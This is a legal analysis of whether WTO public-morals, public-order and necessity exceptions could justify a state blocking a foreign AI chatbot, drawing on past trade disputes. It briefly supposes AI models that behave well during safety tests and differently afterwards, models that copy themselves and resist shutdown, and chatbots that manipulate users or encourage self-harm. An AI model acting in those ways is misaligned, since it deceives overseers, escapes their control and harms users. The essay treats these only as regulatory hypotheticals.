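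In *US–Tariff Measures* (2020), the United States defended extra tariffs on Chinese goods as a response to unfair trade practices, including the theft of technology. According to *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026), the panel accepted that moral norms can have an economic side. The panel considered design and necessity together, and the defence failed because the United States did not explain how taxing the particular products it had chosen would protect American morals. A government would have the same problem if it blocked a chatbot to punish the developer's home country for something unrelated to the chatbot.

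### The defence of the American tax credits

Public morals was the United States' only defence in the dispute over its Inflation Reduction Act (DS623). The Act gave clean energy projects a bonus tax credit if all their structural steel and iron, and a rising share of their other components, were American. China complained. The United States did not contest that the bonus broke WTO rules, but argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through conduct that Americans consider wrong. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) traced these morals to the US Constitution and to laws ranging from the Sherman Act of 1890, on competition, to a 2021 law against forced labour.

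The panel accepted two of the four alleged moral standards, those against forced labour and theft, neither of which China had disputed. It did not accept the standard against unfair competition, because the Chinese conduct that the United States objected to went well beyond what American competition statutes prohibit. It rejected the standard against coercion because the United States had not explained what it covered. Zhou adds that the panel left open the possibility of a broader standard if a state could show that several of its laws rest on the same values.

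This is hard to reconcile with the seal ruling, under which a panel need not identify a standard's exact content. The two rulings are probably compatible if a state can leave a standard's exact limits undefined but must say what it is broadly about. A moral standard against "unsafe AI" might be too vague, while one against machines that pose as humans to win people's trust would give a panel something to examine.

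China also offered evidence that the United States subsidised industries and sought dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI. The panel found that this "cast doubt on the existence of a broad and unitary public moral" (quoted in Naidu). Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, conclude that consistency has become a condition of moral credibility. That probably goes too far, since the seal ruling allows a state to treat similar concerns differently, but inconsistent behaviour can be evidence that the standard does not exist. If a government blocked a foreign chatbot for manipulating its users while paying a domestic company to build one that did the same, a panel could reasonably doubt that its society thinks such manipulation wrong.

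The defence of the tax credits failed even under the two accepted standards, because the panel found that the United States had not designed the credits to protect morals. Galbraith and Wu report that the panel went beyond asking whether the measure was "not incapable" of protecting morals and examined its actual purpose. The Act and its regulations did not mention morals, and officials and senators had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and the bonus rules excluded steel from American allies as well as from China. Even at their strictest, the rules for manufactured components allowed up to 45% to come from China.

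The panel stopped there and did not consider necessity or the opening clause. The United States appealed in February 2026 to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, so the ruling is not binding. A later panel could follow it or return to the easier test from the Colombian dispute. Nearly any AI block would pass the easier test, because blocking a chatbot is plainly capable of preventing the harm the chatbot does. Under the stricter test, much would depend on what officials said before they imposed the block.

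The stricter test also favours bans over milder measures. If a government only taxes a foreign chatbot or denies it a subsidy, a panel may ask why the government still allows the sale of a service it considers immoral. A complete ban expresses disapproval more clearly, but it is harder to defend as necessary.

### Which AI concerns would qualify

No WTO tribunal has ruled on an AI concern, but the earlier cases give a fair idea of which ones it would accept.

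Sexual deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images or videos of real people, raise a moral concern that a tribunal would almost certainly recognise. States have long restricted pornography on moral grounds. Marwell found import restrictions on pornographic or obscene material in countries as different as South Korea, Honduras, Israel and Nigeria. Many legislatures now treat deepfakes as a wrong done to the person shown, and in 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish them without that person's consent. Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked the chatbot Grok over such images in January 2026, would have had little trouble showing that public morals were at stake.

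Protecting children should also qualify, since the betting panel accepted underage gambling as a concern. But the state has to specify the harm. Sexual conversations with a child and encouragement to self-harm offend moral standards nearly everywhere. A complaint that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their homework is about education policy, and calling it a moral matter would be less convincing.

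Manipulative companion chatbots are a harder case. A Chinese rule that took effect on 15 July 2026 bans AI services from manipulating users' feelings in ways that lead them to make poor decisions, and from making it their goal to replace social interaction. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*). If a foreign supplier also lost access and its government complained, China could argue that exploiting lonely people is wrong. It could cite an April warning in the *People's Daily* that the apps were damaging mental health and real relationships. The damage to mental health fits the health exception better, but the objection to manipulation is a moral one.

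Stanciuc also reports that some people suspect the government's real aim is to raise the birth rate. Suspicion alone would not defeat the defence, but internal documents about marriage and births could under the stricter design test, unless China persuaded the panel that family life was itself the moral concern.

Whether a deceptive model raises a moral issue depends on who is deceived. If a chatbot lies to customers to get their money, the wrong is very close to fraud, which the betting panel accepted. AI researchers also call a model deceptive if it behaves well during safety tests and differently afterwards. That is a technical risk, and calling it a breach of "standards of right and wrong conduct" is awkward because it is unclear whose conduct is wrong. Calling the risk a moral issue adds very little unless a person has done something wrong, so the state would do better to object to the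 developer's conduct, for example if the company sold a model that it knew had misled inspectors.

Loss of human control belongs mainly under public order. A model that copied itself across computer networks and resisted attempts to shut it down could threaten power supplies, payments and emergency services, all of which society needs to function. Footnote 5 makes this argument difficult, because the state would need evidence that this particular model posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. The concern also has a moral version, that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines, but this would support a ban on certain uses of AI much better than a ban on a general chatbot.

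A state can invoke the public order ground only for services. If the same model were built into an imported toy or robot, the state would have to rely on public morals or another exception.

Governments could present political content as a matter of either public morals or public order. Democracies restrict such content too. Canada, for example, has reported import restrictions on hate propaganda and on treasonous or seditious material. In the dispute over books and films, the panel only assumed that the material China wanted to screen could harm public morals, and no tribunal has decided how far a state may go in protecting itself from criticism. Footnote 5 refers to the fundamental interests of society, which are not the same as those of the party in power. Banning a chatbot that incites ethnic violence would easily count as protecting public order. The government would have a much weaker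 public order claim if the chatbot merely contradicted the official account of a massacre, though it might still invoke public morals.

Job losses are the least promising ground for the defence. In the tax credit dispute, the panel distinguished moral principles from norms tied solely to economic values, and said that economic aims "are not synonymous with" protecting public morals. A government could rely on the Brazilian case to argue that mass unemployment excludes people from society. But if it blocked only foreign models and let domestic ones replace the same workers, a panel would probably conclude that its real aim was to protect a local industry.

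### Proving that the standard exists

A state has to prove both that its society holds the moral standard and that it adopted the measure to protect that standard. A document may prove only one of these. For example, a survey taken a year after a block may show that the public considers AI-made sexual images wrong, but it doesn't show why the government acted.

Statutes are the best evidence that a standard exists. In the tax credit dispute, the panel accepted that a law prohibiting some conduct can be prima facie evidence that society considers it wrong, but it would not extend the standard beyond what the law covered. A country that bans sexual deepfakes can therefore use that law to show a standard against them, but it would need more evidence to show one against AI models that escape human control. The European Union has good evidence of a standard against manipulation, because its AI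 Act prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people significant harm.

Parliamentary hearings and official reports can also show why the state acted, if they predate the block. Zhou reports that when officials had labelled concerns as economic or security concerns, the panel did not treat them as moral ones. AI regulators often use security terms such as "threats" and "vulnerabilities". If the block applies to a service, such terms could support a public order defence, but a regulator who also thinks the developer has done something wrong should say so at the time.

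Surveys can help a tribunal if they measure whether people think a particular practice is wrong, such as selling a companion chatbot that discourages its users from leaving. A survey showing that most people are worried about AI would be less useful, because people can worry about something without thinking it is wrong.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI advises that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. It is not binding, but it would help a state show that its concern about human control reflects a recognised ethical position. It would be weaker evidence that the state's own public holds that position, or that a particular chatbot violates it.

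Religious teaching can also support the defence. Pope Leo XIV devoted the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. A largely Catholic country could cite it together with statements by its own bishops and legislators. Other countries could cite it to show that the concern is widely shared, though a church's teaching does not by itself establish a national standard. In either case, the state would have to connect the encyclical to the specific conduct it banned.

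### How wide the exception should be

Marwell worried that the betting panel had made the exception too narrow. Because the panel relied so heavily on other countries' practice, he thought later tribunals might expect every state to show that others shared its moral view. Yet a state needs the exception most when other countries disagree with it. He found that Israel restricted imports of non-kosher meat on moral grounds, as Singapore did with some video tapes and laser discs. Some companion chatbots recreate dead relatives. If one country considered this a desecration and no other country objected, a rule requiring shared practice would leave it without a defence.

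Marwell proposed letting each state define its own morals but requiring substantial evidence that its people hold them. Suitable evidence would include historical practice, opinion polls, referendum results and statements by accredited religious leaders. The tribunal would then decide only whether the belief exists, not whether it is important enough to protect. Marwell accepted that this might allow too many laws to qualify, since almost any law against a behaviour expresses a view about right and wrong. He relied on the rules about less restrictive alternatives and discrimination to catch protectionism.

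The seal ruling gave states the freedom Marwell wanted without clearly requiring the evidence. Pauwelyn objected in a blog post, *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014). He pointed out that a government could apparently prove a moral concern just by writing it into the law and its legislative history. He asked what would then stop a government from claiming that its people abhor any imported product it wants to keep out, and how foreign companies could know what they must do to gain access if nobody has to state the moral standard precisely. A vague standard would be a serious problem for an AI developer, which can retrain a model to refuse certain requests only if the government says which answers are unacceptable.

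In *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, Serpin (2016) replied that the fear was exaggerated. The defending state still bears the burden of proof and cannot simply assert that its people hold a belief. Even if it clears this step, it must satisfy the necessity test and the opening clause, which had defeated the defence in all three leading cases. Serpin also argued that a WTO tribunal would intrude on countries' sovereignty if it told them what their morals are, and that this could threaten the stability of the trading system.

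Serpin and Pauwelyn disagree mainly about whether a government's lawmaking record is evidence or just another assertion. In a democracy, the record may include hearings at which opponents spoke and a vote that the government could have lost. Serpin concedes that the problem is harder where the government imposes policy from above and outsiders cannot tell what the public believes. The betting panel's definition may help such governments, since it includes standards maintained "on behalf of" a community. But if users protest a ban, as some did when the Chinese companion apps disappeared, the complaining state could argue that the government does not speak for them.

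The tax credit ruling supports Serpin's view that the exception has limits, and those limits applied at a step where Pauwelyn thought hardly any remained. Still, tribunals have accepted concerns about gambling, seal welfare, money laundering, the digital divide, forced labour and theft, so Todd Tucker overstates the difficulty when he writes in the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden’s Clean Energy Law* (2026) that it is quite hard to convince a panel that anything is a public moral. The American defence was unusually poorly documented, as Tucker notes, because no records showed that the officials who designed the bonus saw it in moral terms.

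### Objecting to how a model was trained abroad

A government may object to how a company made a model even if the model itself is harmless. The developer might have used forced labour to sort its training data, or built the model from files stolen from a competitor. If this happened in another country, the blocking state is less obviously protecting its own morals.

The seal dispute suggests that a state may act on such objections. The Appellate Body accepted the moral aim of the European Union's ban even though many of the hunts took place outside the Union. The European Union had argued that buying and selling the products was wrong in itself, so the ban also concerned what Europeans did at home. The Appellate Body recognised that the exception might have a territorial limit but did not decide the point, because the parties had not argued it. Marwell mentions a similar proposal to let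 states ban textiles made by child labour if their own people broadly agree that the practice is immoral.

By the same reasoning, a government could argue that its citizens do not want to use, or pay for, an AI model produced by forced labour. It would help that the tax credit panel accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns. But the ban would have to single out models made that way. The American bonus excluded foreign steel whether or not it was made with forced labour, which counted against the claim that the bonus was a moral measure. A ban on every model from a country where some developers use forced labour would have the same defect.

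A developer's failure to test its model before release poses less of a territorial problem, because the danger arises where people use the model. The state can rely on the risk to its own public without claiming authority over laboratories abroad.

A government would find it harder to justify banning a service because its model was trained on copied books. The panel accepted a moral standard against theft in a case about stolen trade secrets and economic espionage, but countries disagree about whether training on copyrighted books without permission is illegal. A government that lets its own developers do this would struggle to show that its society regards it as theft.

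## How the necessity test weighs a ban

A government that has shown that its block serves public morals or public order must then show that the block is necessary. China lost the dispute over books and films on this requirement. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, counted how states fared when they relied on the GATT and GATS exceptions and found that 61% failed the necessity test. The failure rate was 37.5% under exceptions that require only that a measure "relate to" its aim, such as the one for conserving natural resources.

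### What goes into the weighing

Necessity is an objective standard, so a government's sincere belief that it had to act is not enough. In the betting ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that statutes, their legislative history and officials' statements are relevant, but it left panels free to disagree with them. A panel can also look at how the measure operates and the other side's evidence. If a regulator announces that its block has removed a danger, but the chatbot still opens in any browser, the panel can disregard the announcement.

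A tribunal first considers how important the aim is. The more vital the interest, the more readily it will accept a measure as necessary. This factor rarely decides a case, because panels rate most aims very highly. The betting panel called the American interests "vital and important in the highest degree". A later panel said the same of Colombia's fight against money laundering, but Colombia still failed to justify its tariff. A government trying to prevent poisonings would do well on this factor, as would most other defending governments.

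The tribunal then considers how much the measure contributes to the aim and how much it restricts trade. As the WTO Appellate Body explained in the Colombian dispute, a measure that contributes only a little may be justified if it hardly restricts trade, while a highly restrictive one may fail even if it contributes a great deal. A rule that chatbots must display a warning could pass on modest evidence that users notice it. A block needs a stronger case, although a month's suspension of one chatbot restricts much less trade than a permanent ban on all foreign ones.

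Finally, the tribunal considers the factors together. The Appellate Body describes necessity as a range, with measures that merely help at one end and indispensable ones at the other. A necessary measure must lie "significantly closer to the pole of 'indispensable'". A state must therefore show more than that its block does some good, though it does not have to prove that nothing else could work. In most cases, the panel also compares the measure with milder alternatives.

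A commitment to open the market does not make the necessity test stricter. The betting panel faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate, partly because the country had committed to admit betting services. The Appellate Body did not see how such a commitment affected whether a measure was necessary to protect morals. A state that has committed to full access for foreign data processing therefore faces the same test as one that has made no commitment and has breached only the most-favoured-nation duty.

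### How much a ban must contribute

The main ruling on contribution concerns Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer. Brazil imposed the ban because discarded tyres catch fire and give disease-carrying mosquitoes a place to breed. It relied on the exception for life and health, which also requires a measure to be "necessary". The European Communities objected that Brazil had never shown how much the ban would reduce the number of waste tyres.

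The panel had no such figure, so it tested Brazil's reasoning one step at a time. Without the imports, drivers would buy either new tyres, which last longer, or used Brazilian tyres retreaded locally. The evidence showed that Brazil had the factories to retread them. Either way, people would throw away fewer tyres, which would reduce the risk of fire and disease. The WTO Appellate Body accepted this reasoning in 2007, although it said that estimates "would have been very useful". It also allowed states to rely on effects that take years to appear, as with measures against climate change.

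The Appellate Body expected more of a ban than of a milder measure. It thought a panel would find it difficult to call an import ban necessary unless the ban was "apt to make a material contribution" to its aim. Brazil had argued that even a marginal contribution would be enough because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible, but the Appellate Body disagreed. A government that declares zero tolerance for AI-assisted poisoning would likewise struggle to defend a ban that barely reduces the risk.

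In the seal dispute, the panel treated a "material" contribution as the minimum that every ban had to make. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this, because contribution is only one factor and has no fixed threshold. It then upheld a rather vague finding that the European ban "is capable of making and does make some contribution". The trade statistics were incomplete, and the Appellate Body doubted that the panel could have been more precise. It also let the panel assume that lower demand for seal products would mean fewer seals killed, and so fewer killed inhumanely.

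Colombia did not get the same benefit of the doubt for its tariff on cheap clothes and shoes. The higher rates applied to all imports below a certain price, and nobody could say what share of them involved money laundering. According to one Colombian government document, undervaluing imports was not among the most common ways of laundering money. Francois and Whittaker likewise conclude in *Colombia* that the tariff did not directly target the problem Colombia used to justify it.

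The tariff's effect on trade was also unclear, because the panel had found it less restrictive than a ban but had not determined how much less. The WTO Appellate Body held that the tariff could not be properly weighed without clear evidence on these two factors, and that Colombia had therefore failed to prove it necessary. *The AB Report On Colombia* (2016), a blog post on the ruling, calls this ending "rather peculiar" and asks when a tribunal's inability to complete its analysis becomes a state's failure to prove its case.

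The seal and Colombian rulings are hard to reconcile, because the evidence of contribution was thin in both disputes. The best explanation is probably that the seal ban acted directly on the trade Europeans objected to, while the Colombian tariff fell on many honest importers to reach an unknown number of criminals. By that reasoning, blocking an app made to undress people in photographs is like the seal ban. Blocking a general chatbot because some people ask it about poisons is more like the tariff, since most of the conversations the block prevents are harmless. The government would need at least a rough idea of how much dangerous use there was and how much of it the block would stop.

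### Remote betting compared with AI

The American betting ban did well at this stage even though it badly hurt Antigua. *The WTO Appellate Body Gambles on the Future of the GATS* (Tran, 2006) reports that by 1999 Antigua had more than a hundred licensed internet gambling operators, whose revenue that year exceeded a tenth of the country's gross domestic product. The panel recognised the ban's "significant restrictive trade impact". But it set this against a detailed account of the risks of remote betting, and the WTO's Appellate Body concluded that the panel had not given the trade impact much weight.

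The panel pointed to the volume, speed and international reach of the transactions, the near anonymity of the customers, the low barriers to entry for suppliers, and the isolation in which people gamble. It also linked remote betting specifically to every problem the United States had named except organised crime, and the lack of that link did not defeat the defence. No tribunal has applied this reasoning to AI, so a government could use it only by analogy.

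Concerns about speed and reach apply well to some AI risks. A chatbot can serve millions of people in many countries at once, and a model that produces fake sexual images or attacks computers can do great damage within hours. Speed matters much less for a companion chatbot, where the harm may develop over months of conversation.

Anonymity is a weaker argument for a ban. A betting site may not know whether its customer is an adult or where the money came from, and a chatbot that requires no login has the same problem. But many AI developers require accounts, take card payments and store conversations, so they may know more about their users than a casino knows about someone who pays in cash. Users are most anonymous when they run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask, and a block does little to stop them from doing so.

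Betting sites are hard to supervise because they are easy to set up, so a new one can replace each one that closes. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that only a few companies do it, and a regulator can deal with each of them individually, which makes a blanket ban harder to defend. Having so few companies may help a government that blocks a single model, though, because users have fewer equally capable models to switch to. Apps built on someone else's model are much more like betting sites, since a small team can launch one cheaply.

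Isolation is the closest match between gambling at home and AI services, at least for companion chatbots. Someone gambling alone at home has nobody nearby to notice that the rent money is gone. A teenager who confides only in a chatbot is in a similar position, and the chatbot may be part of the reason for the isolation. An accountant who uses a model at work is not isolated in this way, because colleagues and an employer can check the results. A government relying on isolation would do better to block only the consumer app and let business customers keep their access.

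The analogy with gambling fails in one important respect, because chatbots have no in-person version. The United States could contrast remote betting with betting in person, where staff can see the customer. The panel accepted that the American concerns were "specific to the remote supply" of gambling, and it dismissed alternatives that did not address them. A domestic chatbot is as fast, anonymous and solitary as a foreign one, so these features are a reason to regulate all chatbots, not to block only foreign ones. A government would need evidence about a particular foreign model to justify blocking it.

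A panel might also give more weight to lost trade than the betting panel did. The United States objected to remote betting itself, but a government that blocks a general chatbot also stops its developer from selling translation, tutoring and programming help, which the government may not object to.

### When users get around a block

Suppose a government blocks a foreign chatbot that encourages self-harm when users talk about it. In this invented example, one million people in the country used the chatbot before the block. A year later, 150,000 of them still reach it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. Another 100,000 use open-weight copies of the same model, and 250,000 have switched to domestic chatbots with the same fault. The other 500,000 use safer chatbots or none.

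| People counted as still exposed | Number | Fall in exposure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 0 | 100% |
| VPN users | 150,000 | 85% |
| VPN users and users of copies | 250,000 | 75% |
| VPN users, users of copies and users of faulty domestic chatbots | 500,000 | 50% |

Even a fall of 50% would probably be a material contribution, but the figure ranges from 50% to 100% depending on which leaks the panel counts.

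A panel would almost certainly count the VPN users, because they are still using the blocked service. But the block does not have to stop everyone. In the tyre dispute, the panel was satisfied that the ban would reduce the piles of waste, even if it did not eliminate them. Who the VPN users are matters more. An 85% fall in users may be a fair measure of success if the government wants to protect vulnerable teenagers who might come across the chatbot by chance. If it wants to stop poisoners, the same fall might reduce the danger very little, because the most determined poisoners are also the most likely to use a VPN.

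The panel should also count the open-weight copies. The WTO Appellate Body approved of how the tyre panel had examined what would replace the banned imports, and a copy of the same model is an obvious replacement. Copies may be more dangerous than the original, because users can remove the safeguards. If copies were twice as risky as the original, the 100,000 people using them would count as 200,000, and the block would reduce overall risk by 40% instead of 50%. If copies were six times as risky, the block would not reduce overall risk at all.

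The domestic chatbots would weaken the defence most. Domestic replacements helped Brazil because its retreading firms used up tyres that would otherwise have become waste, but here they reproduce the harm. The government could claim that it meant only to keep out one particular model, but a panel makes its own finding about a measure's aim and would probably see the aim as protecting people from self-harm. The government could largely solve this problem by applying the same rule to domestic chatbots. If their 250,000 users then moved to safer services, exposure would fall by 75% instead of 50%.

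The complaining government would still need evidence that users had switched. In the seal dispute, Canada and Norway argued that skins from Greenland, which the European Union still admitted, would replace theirs and that Greenland's hunts were crueller. Norway compared the roughly 80,000 skins that Greenland traded each year with average European imports of about 20,000 from Canada and Norway. The European Union replied that this comparison left out raw skins, and that Canada alone had exported more than 100,000 of those to it in 2006. Norway answered that many of them were only passing through. The panel could not draw firm conclusions from the data and did not find a replacement effect. The WTO Appellate Body saw no reason to overturn that decision.

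A complaining government would have to show both that people had moved to other chatbots and that those chatbots were at least as harmful. VPN use and private copies are hard to measure, so a panel may miss some evasion of the ban.

The government could also make some leaks less important by how it describes its moral aim. The European Union objected both to the inhumane killing of seals and to Europeans taking part in the trade as buyers. On the second concern, the panel looked only at the ban's design and how it was likely to work. A government could similarly argue that a decent society does not allow companies to sell a chatbot that encourages self-harm, even if some people will find it anyway. VPN users and private copies would then matter much less, but faulty domestic chatbots would still matter because companies would be selling them openly.

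Governments sometimes weaken a ban through their own exemptions, for example by letting universities use a blocked service. In the tyre dispute, Brazil kept admitting some retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. The panel left these imports out when it assessed how much the ban contributed to its aim. The Appellate Body did the same but said this was not the only possible approach, so another panel might count such imports.

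### Whether tribunals really weigh anything

Several scholars doubt that the WTO's tribunals weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks at all. Ortino (2008), commenting on the betting ruling, points out an apparent contradiction. The Appellate Body says it balances a measure's contribution against its effect on trade, but also says that each state may choose its own level of protection. If a state may choose to accept almost no risk, a tribunal cannot easily rule that the last bit of safety isn't worth the lost trade.

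Ortino contrasts the WTO test with European Union law, under which a court may strike down even a measure that is necessary to protect the environment if it harms trade disproportionately. He thinks the factors in the WTO test serve only to determine whether a less restrictive measure would protect the public equally well.

Regan (2007), in *The Meaning of 'Necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV*, goes further and argues that the Appellate Body had never, up to then, balanced costs and benefits. Each time, it had stated the balancing test and then decided according to the level of protection the state had chosen. Regan thinks this was right, because the treaties do not authorise balancing and foreign interests are safe from inefficient harm without it. Fontanelli (2012), in *Necessity Killed the GATT*, calls the language of weighing and balancing "misleading rhetoric". Tran thinks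 the Appellate Body should have taken the balancing more seriously, and criticises it for not addressing the American ban's effect on trade.

If Regan is right, a government with a very low tolerance for AI risk is in a strong position. It could block a chatbot that millions of people find useful, and the panel would ask only whether the block worked well enough and whether a milder measure would work as well, without weighing the lives saved against the lost trade.

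The European Communities raised the same objection in the tyre dispute, complaining that the panel had claimed to weigh the factors but "has not actually done it". The WTO Appellate Body replied that the panel appeared to have considered that the ban's contribution outweighed the harm to trade, given the importance of health and the environment. This answer is not very satisfying, because the panel had never estimated how large the contribution was.

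Two other disputes offer better evidence of weighing. The Appellate Body refused to let Brazil rely on a marginal contribution, whatever level of protection Brazil had chosen. Colombia lost before anyone compared its tariff with the three alternatives Panama had proposed, which would be odd if the test were only a search for a milder measure. But Colombia lost because its evidence was unclear, not because the tribunal found that the tariff's harm to trade outweighed its benefits. Regan's account therefore needs some correction, but a government should still worry more about proving that its block works than that the benefits exceed the lost trade.

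Ortino also accepts that tribunals cannot avoid all balancing, because deciding what level of protection a state is really pursuing involves judgment. The seal panel found that the European ban achieved less protection than the European Union claimed to seek, and said it would bear this in mind when considering alternatives. The same could happen to a government that claims to tolerate no risk from chatbots but whose block, as in the invented example, only halves exposure. A panel might then ask whether a milder measure could also halve exposure, rather than whether it could eliminate the risk.

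## Less restrictive alternatives to a ban

Even an effective ban can fail the necessity test if another measure would have protected the public equally well while restricting trade less. In a dispute over AI, the complaining government will nearly always be able to propose an alternative, since a developer can retrain a model, switch off one of its functions or limit who may use it. The tribunal then has to decide whether that alternative would have worked.

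### Who has to propose an alternative

In the betting ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a measure counts as necessary if the defending state's evidence is good enough and the complaining state names no alternative. If the complaining state names one, the defending state must show that it is not "reasonably available".

A state can rule out a proposed alternative by showing that it is "merely theoretical in nature", for instance because the state is not capable of carrying it out. It can also show that the alternative would impose an undue burden, such as "prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties". Even a cheap and practical measure does not count as an alternative if it would give the public less protection than the state has chosen.

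Suppose a government blocks a foreign chatbot that writes working malware. The developer's home government might propose that officials read users' conversations instead, or that the chatbot display a warning. The blocking government could dismiss both proposals, because the first would take an impossible number of officials and criminals would ignore the second. It would have much more trouble dismissing a proposal that the developer filter out requests for malware, particularly if a rival chatbot already did so successfully.

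The betting panel, by contrast, had thought that a state must have "explored and exhausted" all reasonably available options consistent with WTO rules before adopting a measure that breaks them. It therefore concluded that the United States should have consulted Antigua before and while imposing its ban. The United States objected that "necessity is a property of the measure itself", and that its diplomatic efforts therefore could not determine whether the ban was necessary.

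The Appellate Body reversed the panel because consultations are "by definition a process". Their outcome is unknown, so a tribunal cannot compare it with the ban. A government that blocks an AI model therefore does not lose the defence by refusing to negotiate first. But if talks produce a definite offer, such as a developer's promise to install a particular filter, the complaining government can propose it as an alternative.

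Antigua also argued that the panel had wrongly considered only measures the United States already used, and only those Antigua had named, even though Antigua said it never had a proper chance to answer the defence. The Appellate Body disagreed, finding that the panel had begun with existing American measures but had not limited itself to them, and that it had no duty to look for alternatives Antigua had not identified. With consultations ruled out, no alternative remained, and the United States won on necessity.

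A complaining government is unlikely to repeat Antigua's mistake. It would probably start by looking at how the blocking state treats similar risks at home, as the betting panel did. If that state manages self-harm risks in domestic chatbots with filters and inspections, the complainant would probably argue that the same measures would be enough for foreign ones.

### Book censors and seal inspectors

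The complaining governments proposed alternatives in the disputes over Chinese publications and European seal products. China lost on this point, but the European Union did not.

The panel in the Chinese dispute was prepared to accept two of China's conditions for approving importers, on suitable staff and organisation and on the State plan, unless a less restrictive alternative was available. The United States proposed that the government review all the content itself before the goods cleared customs, and that companies be free to import without taking part in the review. The panel found that this would protect Chinese morals at least as well while removing the restriction on importers.

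China replied that the proposal would require "tremendous restructuring". It said it would have to train reviewers and post them in many places, upgrade its electronic systems and check newspapers before they went out of date. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the change might cost money but held that a state must prove an undue burden with evidence, and China had supplied no estimate of the cost. Chinese officials already made the final decision on films, audiovisual products and electronic publications. Because the state wholly owned the approved importers, review by government offices would not obviously cost more, and the law allowed the government to charge fees for it.

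China's argument about technical difficulties was no stronger. One of its state-owned importers used internet technology to speed up its reviews, and China did not explain why officials could not do the same. According to CECC, China also argued that importers had to be state-owned because the government could not make private companies bear the substantial cost of content review. Under the US proposal, officials would do the reviewing, so private importers would not have to pay for reviewers.

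The Appellate Body added that China did not have to adopt the American proposal. China had failed to justify its existing rules, but it could choose how to replace them. Likewise, if a government's AI block failed because filters were a less restrictive alternative, the government could replace the block with filters or another lawful measure.

Canada and Norway proposed that the European Union admit seal products from hunts that met animal welfare standards, with certificates and labels to prove it. The panel agreed that this would restrict trade less than the ban but doubted that any version would work. Strict standards would require distinguishing humanely killed seals from the rest, in conditions that made humane killing difficult. Hunters might injure or kill additional seals while trying to get enough that qualified. Reopening the market could also increase the total number killed.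 Lenient standards would be easier to apply but would do little to address Europeans' concerns.

Canada and Norway argued on appeal that the panel had compared certification with perfect protection, which the ban itself did not provide. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed. It took the panel to mean only that a state need not accept an alternative that contributes less to its aim than its existing measure. An alternative to an AI block can therefore match it more easily when more users still reach the service despite the block.

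The Appellate Body also held that costs to an industry may count in deciding whether an alternative is available, especially if they affect the industry's ability or willingness to comply. Canada and Norway had argued that only the state's own costs mattered. An AI safeguard may therefore be unavailable as an alternative to a ban if developers cannot or will not build it. But the blocking state would need evidence of this, and would find the argument very difficult to make if a developer offered to install the safeguard.

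I would argue on the state's behalf that the quality of the evidence alone does not explain the main difference between the two disputes.

China relied on assertion, while the European Union submitted extensive scientific evidence. The two cases also differed in what an inspector would have to check. An official can judge a book by reading it, just as well as an importer's employee can, but an inspector cannot tell from a sealskin how the animal died. China also already ran the proposed system for films, whereas the evidence on seal hunts suggested that certification would be hard to run at all.

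Regulators can find some AI faults by inspection, as they can find objectionable content in a book. They can upload test photographs to check whether a chatbot undresses the people in them, so testing and filtering look like workable alternatives to a ban. A hidden tendency to deceive is harder to detect because the chatbot's answers may not reveal it, just as a sealskin may not reveal how the seal was killed.

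A complaining government should also describe its alternative precisely. The seal panel criticised Canada and Norway for leaving theirs vague. The Appellate Body had "certain doubts" about that criticism, but the panel had still had to guess at strict and lenient versions of the alternative. In an AI dispute, the complainant should specify the filter or test, who would apply it and what result the model must achieve.

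### From warnings to permanent bans

A state has many options short of a permanent ban, and the least restrictive is to require a warning. A warning costs the developer almost nothing and does not keep any service off the market. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. This may help users who are starting to forget this, but a warning does nothing for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who never sees it.

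Disabling one function leaves the rest of the service on sale. This can work very well if the harm comes from that function, but hardly at all if it comes from a general ability such as knowledge of chemistry. Minnesota tried this approach with a law against "nudification", which took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users alter a photograph of an identifiable person to create a realistic image of intimate body parts that the original does not show. A US appeals court has since blocked the law, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A state might argue that a milder rule is unavailable if its own courts would block it, but those courts might well block a complete ban too.

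Age checks make every adult prove their age, which takes away some privacy, and make the developer pay for verification. They protect only children, and only if they work. Indonesia uses them for social media. Mathai (2026), in *‘Grading own homework’*, describes rules under which platforms assess and remove underage accounts themselves, without a dedicated regulator. Indonesia has blocked 4.8 million such accounts, but that number alone does not show how many children remain online. Age checks also would not stop an adult from using a chatbot to harm someone else.

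Mandatory safeguards require a developer to find and reduce risks while its model stays available. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. For such a model, the developer must carry out evaluations, including by trying to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These safeguards cost money and may make the model refuse some harmless requests, but they protect users in every member state.

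The Act gives the European Commission a series of increasingly severe powers, which it has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before taking such steps, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can legally bind the developer to commitments offered there. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

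If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of an American model, the United States could cite the Act's milder powers as alternatives. The Commission would have a strong defence if it had already tried them and the developer had refused to cooperate. A small country could argue that it lacks the staff and bargaining power to copy the European system, but after the ruling against China it would need figures to support this.

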